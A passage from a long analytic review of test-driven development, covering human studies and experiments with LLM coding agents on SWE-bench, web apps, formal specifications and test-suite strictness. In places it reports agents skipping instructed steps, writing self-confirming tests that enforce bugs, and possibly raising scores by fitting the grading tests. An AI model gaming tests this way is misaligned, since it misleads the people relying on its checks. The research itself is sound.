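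Practice seems to change how people work. In a study by Müller and Höfer, cited by Fucci and colleagues, experts in TDD differed from novices most in the length and steadiness of their cycles. If short cycles improve quality, experts may benefit more from TDD than novices, but experts in iterative test-last could have the same advantage. A fair comparison would need people experienced in each method.

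Developers who regularly use test-driven development (TDD) may be hard to find. *Studying Test-driven Development and its Retainment Over a Six-month Time Span* (Baldassarre, Caivano et al., 2021) cites a study of 594 open-source projects in which only 16 developers used TDD for more than a fifth of their code changes. Developers can evidently learn the routine quickly, though. The paper also describes a month-long study in which 30 professionals followed the TDD cycle 80–90% of the time after a short practice session.

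Another objection is that Santos and colleagues did not check whether participants followed the method they were given. If the TDD group often wrote tests after the code and the test-last group sometimes wrote them first, the experiment compared two mixtures of the methods. Mixing would make a real effect of order look smaller, so it could hide a small advantage for TDD, but it cannot by itself explain why TDD came out slightly behind.

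Baldassarre and colleagues addressed the short time scale of earlier experiments by following 30 students for about six months. The students first worked in their usual way, then learned TDD and used it on a new task. At the end of the six months, they did one more task with each approach. They still knew how to apply TDD, but it had no detectable effect on the quality of their programs or on their productivity. This makes it less likely that earlier experiments missed a benefit only because people used TDD on the day they learned it, though it doesn't show what effect years of daily practice would have.

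Few comparisons with human programmers seem to have appeared since 2021. *The role of slicing in test-driven development* (2024) is a controlled experiment, but it tests whether TDD works better with slicing, a technique for picking out the parts of a program that affect a particular result. The evidence for expert TDD on large, long-lived projects therefore still comes mainly from the case studies, whose comparisons are mixed.

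### Working code and independent tests

Nearly all of these experiments grade the finished program, and researchers cannot tell from that grade where a developer's expected answers came from. Suppose a test-last developer runs the bowling program, sees a score of 95 and enters 95 as the expected answer. The test then provides no independent check, but the program still earns full marks if 95 is right. If 95 is wrong, the hidden tests may expose the error, but the grade would be the same if the developer had written no test for that game.

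If test-last developers often copied wrong answers from their programs into their tests, they would miss faults that test-first developers catch and repair, and their programs should score lower on quality. The experiments show no such gap. This is some evidence that copying does little damage on small tasks, but the bowling task gives people little reason to copy. Its instructions give both groups an example input and expected output for each feature, so even a developer who writes the test last can take the answer from the instructions. For these examples, the researchers had fixed the expected answers before anyone in either group wrote code.

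The two groups are also similar in how isolated their tests are from the code. A test-first developer has not yet written the next piece of code but often has a plan for it, and has seen all the code from earlier cycles. As in the shop example, if the developer misreads the rules, the mistake affects both the test and the code, whichever comes first. So the fact that order does not help people does not contradict the finding that isolation helps models.

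Two studies looked at the participants' own tests. Baldassarre and colleagues found that students wrote significantly more tests with TDD, and that these tests were better at detecting faults. *Evaluating advantages of test driven development*, an experiment at a Spanish software company, found that TDD improved unit testing but slowed the work overall. These are the most encouraging results from human developers for fixing the expected answers before writing the code, but neither study isolates the effect of where those answers come from. The students' usual way of working could mean testing at the end or not at all, so they may have caught more faults with TDD simply because they wrote more tests.

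To measure directly whether people copy faults from code into their tests, an experiment could have two groups write tests for the same faulty program, one from the description alone and the other with the code in view. If people copy faults as models do, the group that saw the code should write more tests that require the faulty behavior.

The closest research to this is on *confirmation bias*, the tendency to favor evidence for existing beliefs. *Cognitive Biases in Software Engineering* (2017), a survey of earlier studies, reports that testers design and run more tests that confirm a program's expected behavior than tests that could reveal a failure. It also links the bias to more defects in released software. These findings concern what testers choose to try, which is a different problem from copying a wrong answer. A shop developer who believes orders above 50 ship free might test orders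 of 80 and 100, see both pass, and never try 50. Writing those two tests before the code would not make them stricter.

*A review of possible effects of cognitive biases* (2018) calls this habit a positive test strategy when people apply it to an idea they are still considering, and reserves "confirmation bias" for beliefs they already hold. It also describes an experiment on a closely related bias, which appeared in half of the control group and in 27.5% of the people told to look for evidence both for and against a hypothesis. When Zhao, Zhou and Cohen gave LLMs a similar warning but left the buggy code in view, it barely helped. The experiment with people did not involve software testing, so it remains unclear whether the instruction would help a programmer who is looking at faulty code.

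## Experiments on telling coding agents to write tests first

A developer can ask a coding agent to write tests first by adding a few lines to its instructions. In the experiments so far, that request alone has made little measurable difference to whether the agent's code works. Two systems that build tests into the agent's workflow produced much larger gains, but they also let the agent run the tests and repair its work. Only one comparison, with two runs, comes close to isolating the effect of writing the tests before the code.

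### Whether agents follow the instruction

*TDD inside the agent loop* reports trouble getting agents to follow TDD at all. They often wrote the program before the tests, or skipped watching a new test fail. Some wrote so much code for one test that the next test passed immediately. After several rewrites of the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the routine fairly well, but every session still contained some of these lapses.

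Simple requests about testing are easier for agents to follow. In *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real issues from 12 open-source Python projects. The agent gets an issue and the project's code, and hidden tests check whether its changes fix the issue without breaking anything else. The researchers asked two models to write at least one new test file per issue. GPT-5.2 did so on 466 of the 488 issues where it had written none under the original prompt, and Gemini 3 Pro on 184 of 190. Two other models were told not to write test files, and they complied less often. Kimi K2 Thinking stopped on 70% of the issues where it had previously written them, and DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner on 84%.

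TDD asks for a sequence of actions, which is harder to follow and verify. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (2026) compares real projects' standing instructions to agents with the changes the agents submitted. Agents complied more often than not, but they followed some instructions consistently and others never. When a submitted change contains both a test and the code it tests, a developer who reads only that change can't tell which the agent wrote first. In their survey of test-driven approaches, Liang and colleagues therefore distinguish whether an agent has TDD instructions, whether it carries them out, and whether they help.

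Software can enforce the sequence instead. *TDD Governance for Multi-Agent Code Generation via Prompt Engineering* (Hasanli, Kotilainen and colleagues, 2026) describes a design in which the model only proposes changes and a separate program decides whether to apply them. The program accepts no code until a test has failed, and allows at most three attempts at repair. The paper doesn't measure whether this design leads to better code.

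Another approach checks that tests fail without the patch, but doesn't require the agent to write them first. In *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) run each of the agent's tests twice, once with its patch and once without. A test that passes both times earns no credit, because it can't distinguish the repaired program from the broken one. With this rule, an agent solved 52.8% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 46.8% for eight ordinary attempts, and took about half as many steps. The procedure also steered the agent towards new places in the code, so the rule may not account for all of the improvement.

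### A small trial with no clear gain

The trial in *TDD inside the agent loop* used three programming tasks: checking appointment codes, turning raw records into a report, and running a loyalty-points scheme. Sonnet 4.6 wrote each program with or without TDD instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 then ranked the programs and their tests without being told which instructions had produced them.

There were five batches, each with two TDD solutions and two others. In most of the batches on the two smaller tasks, the solutions written without TDD took the top two places. On the largest task, they came first and last. The author also measured mutation scores, the share of deliberately broken program variants that the tests rejected:

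| Task | Average number of tests, without TDD | Average number of tests, with TDD | Mutation score, without TDD | Mutation score, with TDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment codes | 60 | 21 | 91% | 93% |
| Report | 91 | 35 | 87% | 82% |
| Loyalty points | 72 | 22 | 88% | 85% |

With TDD, the agent wrote about a third as many tests, yet they rejected nearly as many broken variants. This is mildly encouraging for TDD, since each test rejected more variants on average. But some TDD sessions still produced the circular tests described earlier, and in one session a test enforced a bug that added a headcount to a dollar total.

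Three of the trial's five batches used the report task and the same two non-TDD programs, so the whole trial contains only six different programs written without TDD. Opus's rankings also changed between batches. It placed one of those two programs above the other in the first of the three batches and below it in the next two. It first found no correctness bugs in that program, but later found that certain inputs made it crash.

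One batch also included two runs that wrote the tests first but did not work in small cycles. Of these experiments, this comes closest to isolating the effect of order. The two programs ranked second and fifth out of six, and a program written with no instruction about order ranked between them.

### More broken tests, mostly from a few issues

*TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) found evidence against TDD instructions when it tested Qwen3-Coder 30B, a small open model, on the first 100 issues of SWE-bench Verified. The model solved 31 issues with its default instructions and 31 with TDD instructions. The share of previously passing tests that failed after the agent's patch rose from 6.08% with the default instructions to 9.94% with TDD instructions. When the agent also had a map showing which existing tests cover which files, the share fell to 1.82%.

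These percentages depend heavily on a few bad patches. Alonso and colleagues list five issues with severe regressions, which account for 687 of the 799 broken tests under TDD instructions and 406 of the 562 under the default. The last row of this table is a recalculation from their published counts:

| | Default | TDD instructions | TDD instructions and test map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patches submitted | 86 | 75 | 74 |
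| Patches that broke at least one test | 26 | 25 | 25 |
| Existing tests broken | 6.08% | 9.94% | 1.82% |
| Existing tests broken, without the five issues | 1.8% | 1.6% | 1.7% |

Without those five issues, the three conditions are almost the same. Removing a single issue, from the web framework Django, is enough to reverse the ranking of the default and TDD conditions, leaving shares of 6.3% for the default and 5.8% for TDD. On that issue, the patch written under TDD instructions broke all 352 existing tests, while the default patch broke four. On two other Django issues, the TDD patches broke all 251 tests between them, while the default agent submitted no patch and so could not break any.

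Excluding the worst cases would not show that TDD instructions are harmless, because destructive patches are what a developer most wants to avoid. But a patch that breaks every test probably contains one blunder, such as an error that stops a file from loading, rather than hundreds of separate mistakes. The number of damaging patches therefore better shows how often the agent went wrong. By that measure, 30.2% of patches caused damage under the default and 33.3% under TDD instructions, a difference chance could easily produce with so few patches. The apparent benefit of the test map could also be due to chance. The researchers ran no significance tests, and they warn that stronger models may respond differently.

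### Asking for more tests or fewer

Chen and colleagues changed how much the agents tested, not when. They compared each model's run under the revised prompt with a public run of the same model on the same 500 issues:

| Model | Request | Issues solved before | Issues solved after | 95% interval for the change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write a test file | 359 | 359 | −2.8 to 2.8 |
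| Gemini 3 Pro | Write a test file | 371 | 366 | −3.4 to 1.4 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no test files | 317 | 304 | −6.4 to 1.2 |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no test files | 300 | 291 | −5.8 to 2.2 |

None of the changes is statistically significant, but the confidence intervals include effects large enough to matter in practice. Both models that stopped writing tests solved somewhat fewer issues. Together, they gained 91 issues and lost 113. By a rough calculation, chance would produce an imbalance at least this large about one time in eight. The data are therefore compatible with a small benefit from writing tests.

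GPT-5.2's total did not change because the 27 issues it newly solved were offset by 27 it no longer solved. Some of these changes may be unrelated to the prompt, because an agent can solve an issue on one attempt and fail on the next. Chen and colleagues ran each condition only once and used slightly different software versions for some of the comparisons, so they don't attribute the differences to the prompt alone.

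The test files may have mattered so little partly because many of them did not really check anything. In its ordinary runs, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an average of five assertions and 20 statements that only printed a value for each solved issue on which it created test files. A printed value may help an agent understand a program, but it comes with no expected answer, so the agent has to judge whether the value is right. Agents told not to write test files could also still run the project's existing tests or try out code directly, so the experiment compared different amounts of testing rather than testing with no testing.

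### Thinking through tests before writing code

*TDD-Agent* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports more favorable results. Its first experiment used 224 programming puzzles from the LiveCodeBench benchmark. In a single answer, the model had to invent three to five test cases, work out their expected outputs without running code, plan a solution and then write it. The tests were never run, so they could help only through the reasoning that went into them.

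| Prompt | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write the code directly | 53.1% | 45.4% | 39.6% |
| Analyze and plan, then write the code | 68.4% | 67.3% | 43.8% |
| Analyze, write test cases and plan, then write the code | 70.0% | 67.9% | 44.9% |

Writing test cases raised all three models' scores by between 0.6 and 1.7 percentage points, or one to four of the 224 puzzles. Most of the improvement over direct coding came from analysis and planning of any kind. The prompt also beat four other established ways of getting a model to reason before it writes code.

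The second experiment gave an agent 455 functions to complete in eight real Python projects, whose own tests stayed hidden until the end. The full TDD-Agent writes tests, writes the function, runs the tests, and can then revise both for up to ten rounds. The researchers compared it with simpler versions:

| Version | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Qwen3-Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code only, one attempt | 68.4% | 73.6% | 53.0% |
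| Code only, with repeated self-review | 72.1% | 81.5% | 54.1% |
| Tests first, one attempt | 69.9% | 76.5% | 54.5% |
| Tests first, then revise only the code | 70.1% | 79.6% | 57.4% |
| Tests first, then revise code and tests | 78.2% | 90.8% | 59.3% |

Writing tests first, on its own, raised the pass rate by 1.5 to 2.9 points. The full system raised it by 6 to 17 points, but much of that gain came from letting the agent change its tests. When the tests stayed fixed, two of the three models did worse than when they reread their code without tests. Yu and colleagues attribute this to errors in the initial tests, which misdirected the repairs.

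In this experiment, keeping wrong expected answers seems to have done more harm than letting the agent change its tests, which is some evidence against committing to tests first. The experiment didn't include a version that wrote the code first and then revised code and tests together, so the results don't show whether the full system needed to start with the tests.

The freedom to revise did not remove self-confirming checks. In most of the full system's failures, the function passed the agent's own tests but failed the project's hidden tests. Some of the agent's tests expected wrong answers, while others were correct but too weak to expose the fault. Mohsin and colleagues had the same problem. Before special training, only 26.8% of the patches that passed their model's tests were correct.

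### Web applications with acceptance tests written beforehand

The largest gains come from a system called TDDev. *From Runnable Code to Shippable Applications* (Liang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 20 web applications. Each came with human-written acceptance tests, which describe what a user does and what should then appear on the page. A second AI agent opened the finished application in a browser, ran each test, and reported any failure to the agent that had written the code.

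The researchers compared three ways of using these reports. In the incremental version, the coding agent built one feature at a time and had to repair it before moving on. In the whole-project version, it built everything, then repaired all the failures together. In the agentic version, it decided when to test. The baseline agent received the same acceptance tests in writing but no testing tools or repair rounds.

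| Model writing the code | Model testing it | Baseline score | Incremental | Whole-project | Agentic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 67.8% | +16.8 | +15.5 | +23.7 |
| MiniMax-M3 | MiniMax-M3 | 65.1% | +21.5 | +15.8 | +22.3 |
| Qwen3.5 | Qwen3.5 | 75.0% | +4.8 | −4.4 | −0.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.0% | +9.4 | +6.8 | +9.4 |

For Sonnet and MiniMax, these gains are far larger than any a TDD prompt has produced. MiniMax also gained about 17 points inside OpenCode, a more elaborate coding agent, so the benefit doesn't depend on a simple set-up. But the baseline agent had the tests too, so the gains measure the value of running them and repairing the failures. They don't show whether the tests had to exist before the code.

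The score probably overstates how much better the applications became. Sonnet did the final grading of every application on the same human-written tests that the agents had been repairing against, so an agent could raise its score by fitting those particular tests. No held-out set was used to check for this. Sonnet was also the tester during development in two of the four rows, so those agents may have adapted to its way of judging. Such adaptation can't explain MiniMax's gains, because MiniMax tested its own work. The sample is also small, and Qwen3.5, the weakest of the three models on general coding benchmarks, had the highest baseline score.

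With Qwen3.5 as its own tester, the repair loop gave no reliable benefit. The tester often failed to operate a page correctly and then reported the failure as a fault in the application. In one case, it repeated the same mistake in selecting an element through all five repair rounds. Replacing only the tester with Sonnet reduced the share of tests marked as failures from 56% to 21%, and the share of features that the agent abandoned in the incremental version from 49% to 12%. All three versions then beat the baseline, although only the agentic version's gain passed the usual threshold for significance.

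### What the extra tests cost

Models read and write text in units called tokens, and providers charge by the token. In the trial from *TDD inside the agent loop*, the TDD sessions used 3.0 to 8.5 times as many tokens as the others, depending on the task. The difference in price was smaller, because the count includes text that the model reread at each step, which providers usually bill at a discount.

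The small steps in test-driven development (TDD) seem to explain the extra tokens it uses better than writing tests first does. The two runs that wrote tests first without the small cycles used about 270,000 and 620,000 tokens. Sessions on the same task with no TDD instructions used 700,000 to 770,000, and the TDD sessions in that batch used about two million. The TDD sessions took at least 90 turns each, while the test-first runs took 17 and 27.

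TDDev shows a similar pattern. With Sonnet, the incremental version gained 16.8 points over the baseline and used 4.3 million more tokens per application, while the whole-project version gained 15.5 points and used 1.5 million more. Among human programmers, shorter cycles went with better programs, but an agent has to reread much of its context at every step, and 96% of the tokens in the TDDev experiments were input.

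Discouraging tests can greatly reduce token use. Kimi K2 Thinking used 49% fewer input tokens per issue when Chen and colleagues told it not to write test files. It solved 13 fewer issues, but its input per solved issue still fell from about 1.05 million tokens to 0.56 million. When asked to write more tests, GPT-5.2 used 9% more input tokens and 20% more output tokens to solve the same number of issues. Test-first work does not have to use so many more tokens, however. The full TDD-Agent used only 3% to 34% more input tokens than mini-SWE-agent, a widely used general-purpose coding agent, and completed more functions correctly with all three models.

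### Why better tests need not produce better programs

The finding by Konstantinou and colleagues that tests written without sight of the code catch more faults (25% against 14%) seems hard to reconcile with the weak results of TDD prompts. But that experiment counted the faults that tests detected, while most of the experiments here count working programs. A simple calculation connects the two. Let

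- *w* be the share of first drafts that are wrong;
- *d* be the increase in the share of those faults that the tests catch;
- *q* be the chance that the agent repairs a fault correctly once a test has caught it.

The share of working programs then rises by *w* × *d* × *q*. Suppose 40% of first drafts are wrong (*w* = 0.4), detection improves by the full 11 points (*d* = 0.11), and the agent repairs half of the faults it detects (*q* = 0.5). The gain is 0.4 × 0.11 × 0.5 = 0.022, or 11 more solved issues out of 500. The interval for GPT-5.2 in the experiment by Chen and colleagues extends 2.8 points either way, so a comparison of that size could easily miss a 2.2-point gain.

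Wrong tests also do harm. If they reject 5% of the drafts that were already correct, and the agent breaks half of those programs while trying to satisfy them, the loss is 0.6 × 0.05 × 0.5 = 0.015, or 1.5 points, which leaves a net gain of only 0.7 points. All these figures except the 11 points are illustrative, but they show how a real improvement in tests can barely raise the final score.

Of the explanations for the weak results, inaccurate feedback has the best experimental support. In TDDev, replacing an unreliable tester improved the results even with the same model writing the code. The experiment with frozen tests also supports this explanation, since agents did better when they could correct their own mistaken expectations.

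Coding agents' poor adherence to TDD is well documented, but nobody has shown that it explains the results. In the second batch on the report task, Sonnet followed TDD more strictly, yet the TDD programs ranked fourth and last out of six.

Agents may also write tests first without making them independent of the code, because an agent working alone may already have planned the code when it writes its first test. The many failures in which TDD-Agent's code passed the agent's own tests fit this explanation, but the experiment did not compare tests written in the same session as the code with tests written in a separate one.

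Early tests may also be too easy. An author who has not yet written the code knows less about which parts will be difficult, and models that had read a program often chose inputs that were better at triggering its faults. TDD-Agent's tests generally covered more code and rejected more broken variants in later rounds, so its first tests were weaker than its final ones, although the prompt had told the agent to concentrate on typical uses. Easy early tests might explain why TDD instructions did poorly elsewhere, but this is conjecture.

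After reading the records of the trial on the three small tasks, this time knowing which sessions had used TDD, Opus suggested that TDD leads agents to worse designs. The other agents had planned the whole program before writing anything, while the TDD agents tended to keep whatever structure their first test had suggested and left out behavior they had not thought to test. The author then revised the TDD prompt to put more emphasis on design. Of the two programs agents produced with the revised prompt, one ranked first in its batch and the other last.

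Alonso and colleagues suggest two other explanations for the regressions they saw. Long instructions may have crowded useful information out of a small model's limited context, and TDD may have encouraged the agent to attempt larger changes. They did not test the second explanation, and the evidence for the first is mixed. The agent solved just as many issues with their TDD prompt as with the default one, even though the TDD prompt was more than twice as long. Later, with a different model, cutting the instructions from 107 lines to 20 coincided with a rise in solved issues from 12% to 50%. The 50% comes from only ten issues, and the 12% must come from a different set, since 12% of ten is not a whole number.

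## Whether checks written in advance are correct and strict enough

In the TDD-Agent experiment, agents did better when they could correct their first tests than when they had to keep them. Committing to a check early helps only if the check is right. A wrong check can reject a correct solution or accept a wrong one. Models that write checks from a description often make both errors, and wrong programs pass mostly because the checks are incomplete.

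### Stricter checks have more chances to be wrong

*SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) calls a specification *sound* if correct code can satisfy it and *complete* if wrong code cannot. One of its specifications is for a bug in the charting library Matplotlib, which calculated a plot's edges from a simplified set of points and so cut off part of the plot. The specification requires a rectangle that contains every point and has at least one point on each of its four sides. Without the second condition, a rectangle a thousand times too large would pass, so the specification would be incomplete. Requiring a margin around the points instead would make it unsound, because the correct fix leaves no margin.

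Adding tests makes a suite stricter, but each new test may itself be wrong. Suppose each test has a chance *e* of expecting a wrong answer and a chance *c* of catching a particular fault, independently of the other tests. If one failed test is enough to reject a program, then for a suite of *n* tests:

chance of accepting a correct program = (1 − *e*)ⁿ

chance of catching the fault = 1 − (1 − *c*)ⁿ

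If each test independently has a 2% chance of being wrong (*e* = 0.02) and a 5% chance of catching the fault (*c* = 0.05), going from 10 tests to 60 raises the chance of catching the fault from 40% to 95%, but lowers the chance of accepting a correct program from 82% to 30%. Real tests are not independent, because one misreading can spoil several at once, but adding tests still makes missed faults less likely and wrongful rejections more likely. A developer can reduce wrongful rejections by looking into each failure and discarding the wrong tests, which is not possible when a script simply requires a perfect score.

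### Specifications that rule nothing out

A *vacuous* specification accepts every program. In formal verification, software called a prover checks that a conclusion follows from stated assumptions, but the conclusion may only repeat one of them. For the shop, someone might assume that an order's total is more than 0 and at most 1,000, then prove that it is more than 0. The proof is valid, but it doesn't limit what the program charges for shipping. Assumptions that are too narrow also weaken a specification. If the shop's specification covered only orders above 50, the faulty program would satisfy it, because the fault occurs at exactly 50.

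Written specifications and ordinary tests can be vacuous too. *Is This Code Mine?* (Pinto, de Freitas and Ribeiro, 2026) studied 18 pairs of students who built applications with coding agents and had to write each specification before its code. In one project, 13 of the 17 specifications contained only a title and a sentence promising details later. In another, the team wanted to reach the assignment's target of 100,000 lines of code and used a script to generate 13,000 tests, with assertions such as "179 is at most 1,000". No version of the application could have failed these tests because they never loaded it.

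### Formal specifications for 500 real issues

A proof covers every input that the specification allows, while a test covers only the inputs it tries. To find out whether this helps coding agents, Ma and colleagues built a formal specification, a correct implementation and a proof for each of the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified. They did this for three verification tools: Nagini, which checks annotated Python, and Velvet and Lean, which have their own languages. Claude Opus 4.8 then tried to solve all 500 issues under several conditions. As usual, hidden tests decided whether it had succeeded. Where the agent used a prover, the figures are averages over the three tools:

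| What the agent received besides the issue | Issues solved |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.0% |
| A prover, with instructions to write its own specification and verify its code against it | 84.8% |
| The functions and files to change | 88.2% |
| A prover and a correct formal specification | 95.1% |
| A correct specification in structured English | 97.8% |

Writing its own specification did not help the agent solve more issues. In a separate set of runs, an issue counted as solved only if the agent's code also verified against the agent's specification, and the average barely changed (84.7%). The agent could therefore write code and proofs that matched its specifications.

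A correct formal specification raised the result by 10.1 points, but it also revealed where the fix belonged, and that information alone raised the result by 3.2 points. The remaining 6.9 points probably overstate what a specification written in advance could achieve, because the agent that wrote the correct specifications had seen the developers' fix and the hidden tests. It adjusted each specification by checking whether code could satisfy it and still fail those tests. Ma and colleagues rejected specifications that gave away the fix, but a specification could still settle an ambiguous point the way the hidden tests required, where someone who had only the issue would have to guess.

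The English specifications produced the highest score without a prover, so the benefit on hidden tests seems to come from what a specification contains rather than from its formal language. Ma and colleagues argue that formality matters for faults the hidden tests miss. They asked an LLM to write new tests that the agent's patch would fail and the developers' patch would pass. It succeeded for 134 of the 425 unaided patches that had passed every hidden test, or just under a third. Some of these differences may be harmless, because an issue does not always specify the behavior.

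Requiring verification as well as passing tests lowered the score by 0.9 points with a correct formal specification. The search for differences lowered it by 17.8 points with the English specification. These figures are not directly comparable, because verification compares code with the specification, while the search compares a patch with the developers' patch and can flag differences that the specification permits. A fairer comparison would apply the same search to both groups.

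### What the agent's own specifications left out

Ma and colleagues also asked the agent to write specifications without solving the issues, and had three LLM auditors look for errors in them. On average, 56% passed. Only 3.9% failed because wrong code could satisfy the part of the task they described, and 13.1% failed because they would reject correct code. The most common failure, at 42.5%, was a lack of *faithfulness*, meaning the specification did not cover everything the issue required. Suppose the shop calculates shipping both at checkout and on the invoice. A specification that covers only the checkout can define that calculation perfectly and still accept a program that prints the wrong charge on every invoice.

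Another result fits this explanation. When the agent knew which functions to change and wrote its own specification, it solved 91.1% of the issues, even though its code also had to pass verification. When it knew the functions but wrote no specification, it solved 88.2%. The difference is only about 15 issues, but it suggests that writing its own specification helps an agent more once it knows how much the specification has to cover.

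The agent also solved more issues when its specification passed the audit. Specifications failed the audit for 92.3% of the issues it failed to solve and 50.5% of the issues it solved. A rough calculation from these averages gives a success rate of about 97% when the specification passed and 75% when it failed. The auditors had not seen the patches, so knowing the outcome could not bias them. But a difficult issue can lead to both a bad specification and a bad patch, so the correlation does not prove that a better specification would have produced a correct patch.

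Some requirements cannot be expressed as conditions on inputs and outputs. Ma and colleagues also tried their method on 266 Python tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark with larger changes. It worked with all three tools on 242 tasks and failed with every tool on 22, because those 22 changes had no effect that such conditions could express. Most of them only renamed or moved code.

### How strict are test suites written from a specification?

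Most developers write tests rather than proofs. Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *TestSuiteBench*, gave agents detailed specifications of 165 command-line applications and asked for a complete test suite for each, without showing them the program. The researchers measured what share of the tests passed on the real program, and what share of an average of 74 deliberately broken variants (mutants) each suite rejected. They also asked the same agents to build the applications from the same specifications:

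| Model | Tests that passed on the real program | Mutants rejected | Reference tests that the agent's own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.1% | 55.5% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 94.3% | 50.1% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88.2% | 37.9% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.4% | 37.7% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 78.1% | 28.6% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.1% | 19.3% | 65.4% |

The individual tests were mostly correct, but even the best suites missed nearly half of the mutants. The suites by Opus, Sol and Gemini combined missed 41%. In one application, a search command should accept several files, but one mutant ignored every file after the first. Sol tested the command with only one file, so its suite accepted the mutant, while Opus tested it with two and caught the mutant. Another mutant produced a script for the wrong command-line shell. Opus requested a script for the right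 shell but checked only that the result was long and mentioned certain commands, so the wrong script passed.

To test whether unclear specifications were the cause, Egashira and colleagues also let Sol run the real program while it wrote tests. The share of correct tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of mutants that the tests rejected rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. This suggests that the problem was a low *r*, the chance in the earlier fault-detection model that the inputs reach the fault. An agent that can run the correct program can get the right output for any input, but it still has to choose which inputs to test. Sol wrote about 80% fewer tests than the reference suites contained, so many requirements probably went untested.

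Clear specifications still matter a good deal. For 30 applications that their own developers had documented extensively, the test suites Sol wrote from the researchers' specifications rejected 25.5% of the mutants, while those it wrote from the developers' documentation rejected 4.0%. Sol also wrote 40% fewer tests from the documentation, and a larger share of them were wrong.

Egashira and colleagues designed the mutants to be hard to catch, and 73% of them fail exactly one test in a reference suite that typically has several hundred. A score of 55% therefore does not mean that a suite would miss 45% of real bugs. The reference suites reject every mutant only because the researchers dropped the mutants that those suites missed.

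### Suites that reject correct programs

*TestSuiteBench* discards wrong tests before it counts mutants, but an agent working on a new program has no correct version with which to do this. Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, instead judged each suite as a whole. Four models wrote suites from specifications of changes to real Python projects, with one change per project and eight suites for each. The researchers ran every suite on the developers' correct program and, where the same model had produced a wrong program for that change, on the wrong one too:

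| Model | Suites that accepted the correct program | Suites that rejected wrong programs (95% interval) | Projects with a wrong program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 55.9% | 13.0% (1–29%) | 7 |
| Kimi K3 | 35.5% | 68.5% (43–93%) | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 30.1% | 50.8% (23–78%) | 10 |
| GLM-5.2 | 42.2% | 83.5% (67–98%) | 20 |

For three of the four models, most suites did not accept a correct program. This is consistent with the finding in *TestSuiteBench* that most individual tests were right. If 2% to 4% of tests are wrong and a suite has 30 tests, then by the formula given earlier, between 29% and 55% of suites would accept a correct program. Cuadron and Gupta do not report the size of the suites in this comparison, so the calculation shows only that small error rates could be enough to explain the result. Between 11% and 24% of the suites also failed to run, which may account for some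 of the rejections.

The figures for wrong programs are much less certain because they come from so few projects. A high rejection rate is also not good in itself. GLM-5.2's suites rejected 83.5% of the wrong programs, but they accepted fewer than half of the correct ones, so a developer would learn little from seeing a program fail them.

How much harm a false rejection does depends on what the agent is told about it. In another experiment, Cuadron and Gupta told agents that randomly chosen correct changes had failed verification, without giving a reason. About 98% of the resulting repair attempts left the code working. When the researchers rejected one correct change in ten, the share of projects that agents completed fell by at most two percentage points. A wrong test is probably more dangerous than a rejection without a reason, because it requires incorrect behavior, and an agent that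 keeps working until the test passes has to break correct code.

### Testing the check itself

A developer can look for both errors before relying on a check:

| Trial | What it needs | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The check must fail on the unfixed program | The old program | A check that accepts the known fault | A check that fails for an unrelated reason |
| The check must pass on a correct program | A solution that someone already trusts | A wrong expected answer | A condition that happens to fit only this solution |
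| The check must reject mutants | A correct program and broken copies of it | Requirements that the check does not cover | Faults unlike those in the copies |

Ma and colleagues ran all three trials on every specification in their benchmark. They also had LLM auditors try to write wrong programs that satisfied each specification, and they compared their formal version of each fix with the repaired Python code on at least 100,000 inputs. They could do all this because the correct fixes already existed. They still could not guarantee that a specification matched what the people who reported the issue wanted, because those people had described it only in ordinary language.

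Most of these trials can't be run before a solution exists. A test for a bug fix can at least be shown to fail on the old program, but a new program has no earlier version, so every test fails regardless of whether it is correct. A partial substitute is to write example outputs by hand, some right and some wrong, and see whether the check sorts them correctly. For the shop, the check should accept a receipt for 50 with free shipping and reject one with a shipping charge. It should also accept a correct receipt with a different layout, because the rule doesn't mention layout. A valid example unlike the others might have exposed the faulty Matplotlib verifier in *VerifierBench*, which rejected repairs in a folder its author had not considered.

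A red (failing) test proves little until somebody checks why it failed. Before the shop has any shipping code, a correct test for an order of 50 and an incorrect one both fail. A failure is useful when the program runs but gives the wrong answer, for example by charging for shipping when the expected charge is zero.

To select tests for their benchmark, Cuadron and Gupta ran each project's tests three times before the developers' change and three times after it, and kept a new test as evidence of the change only if it failed before and passed after. If the testing software broke down, they reran the tests and did not count the breakdown as a failure. A test with a wrong expected answer or a missing file would normally fail both times, so a later pass suggests that the earlier failure was not caused by a faulty test. A developer who writes a test first can't get this evidence until there is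 a solution, and then needs a reason other than the passing test to trust that solution.

Mutants also need checking. When Egashira and colleagues did not tell an agent to break a program's general logic, it sometimes copied values from the reference test into the mutant. One such mutant failed only if the user entered three particular website names, so another test of the same requirement would miss it unless it used those names. With better instructions, the agent produced a mutant that kept only the first of any three names. Mutation scores could also be used to reward strict tests, but unrealistic mutants would then reward the wrong kind of strictness.

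### When people discover what they want by looking at results

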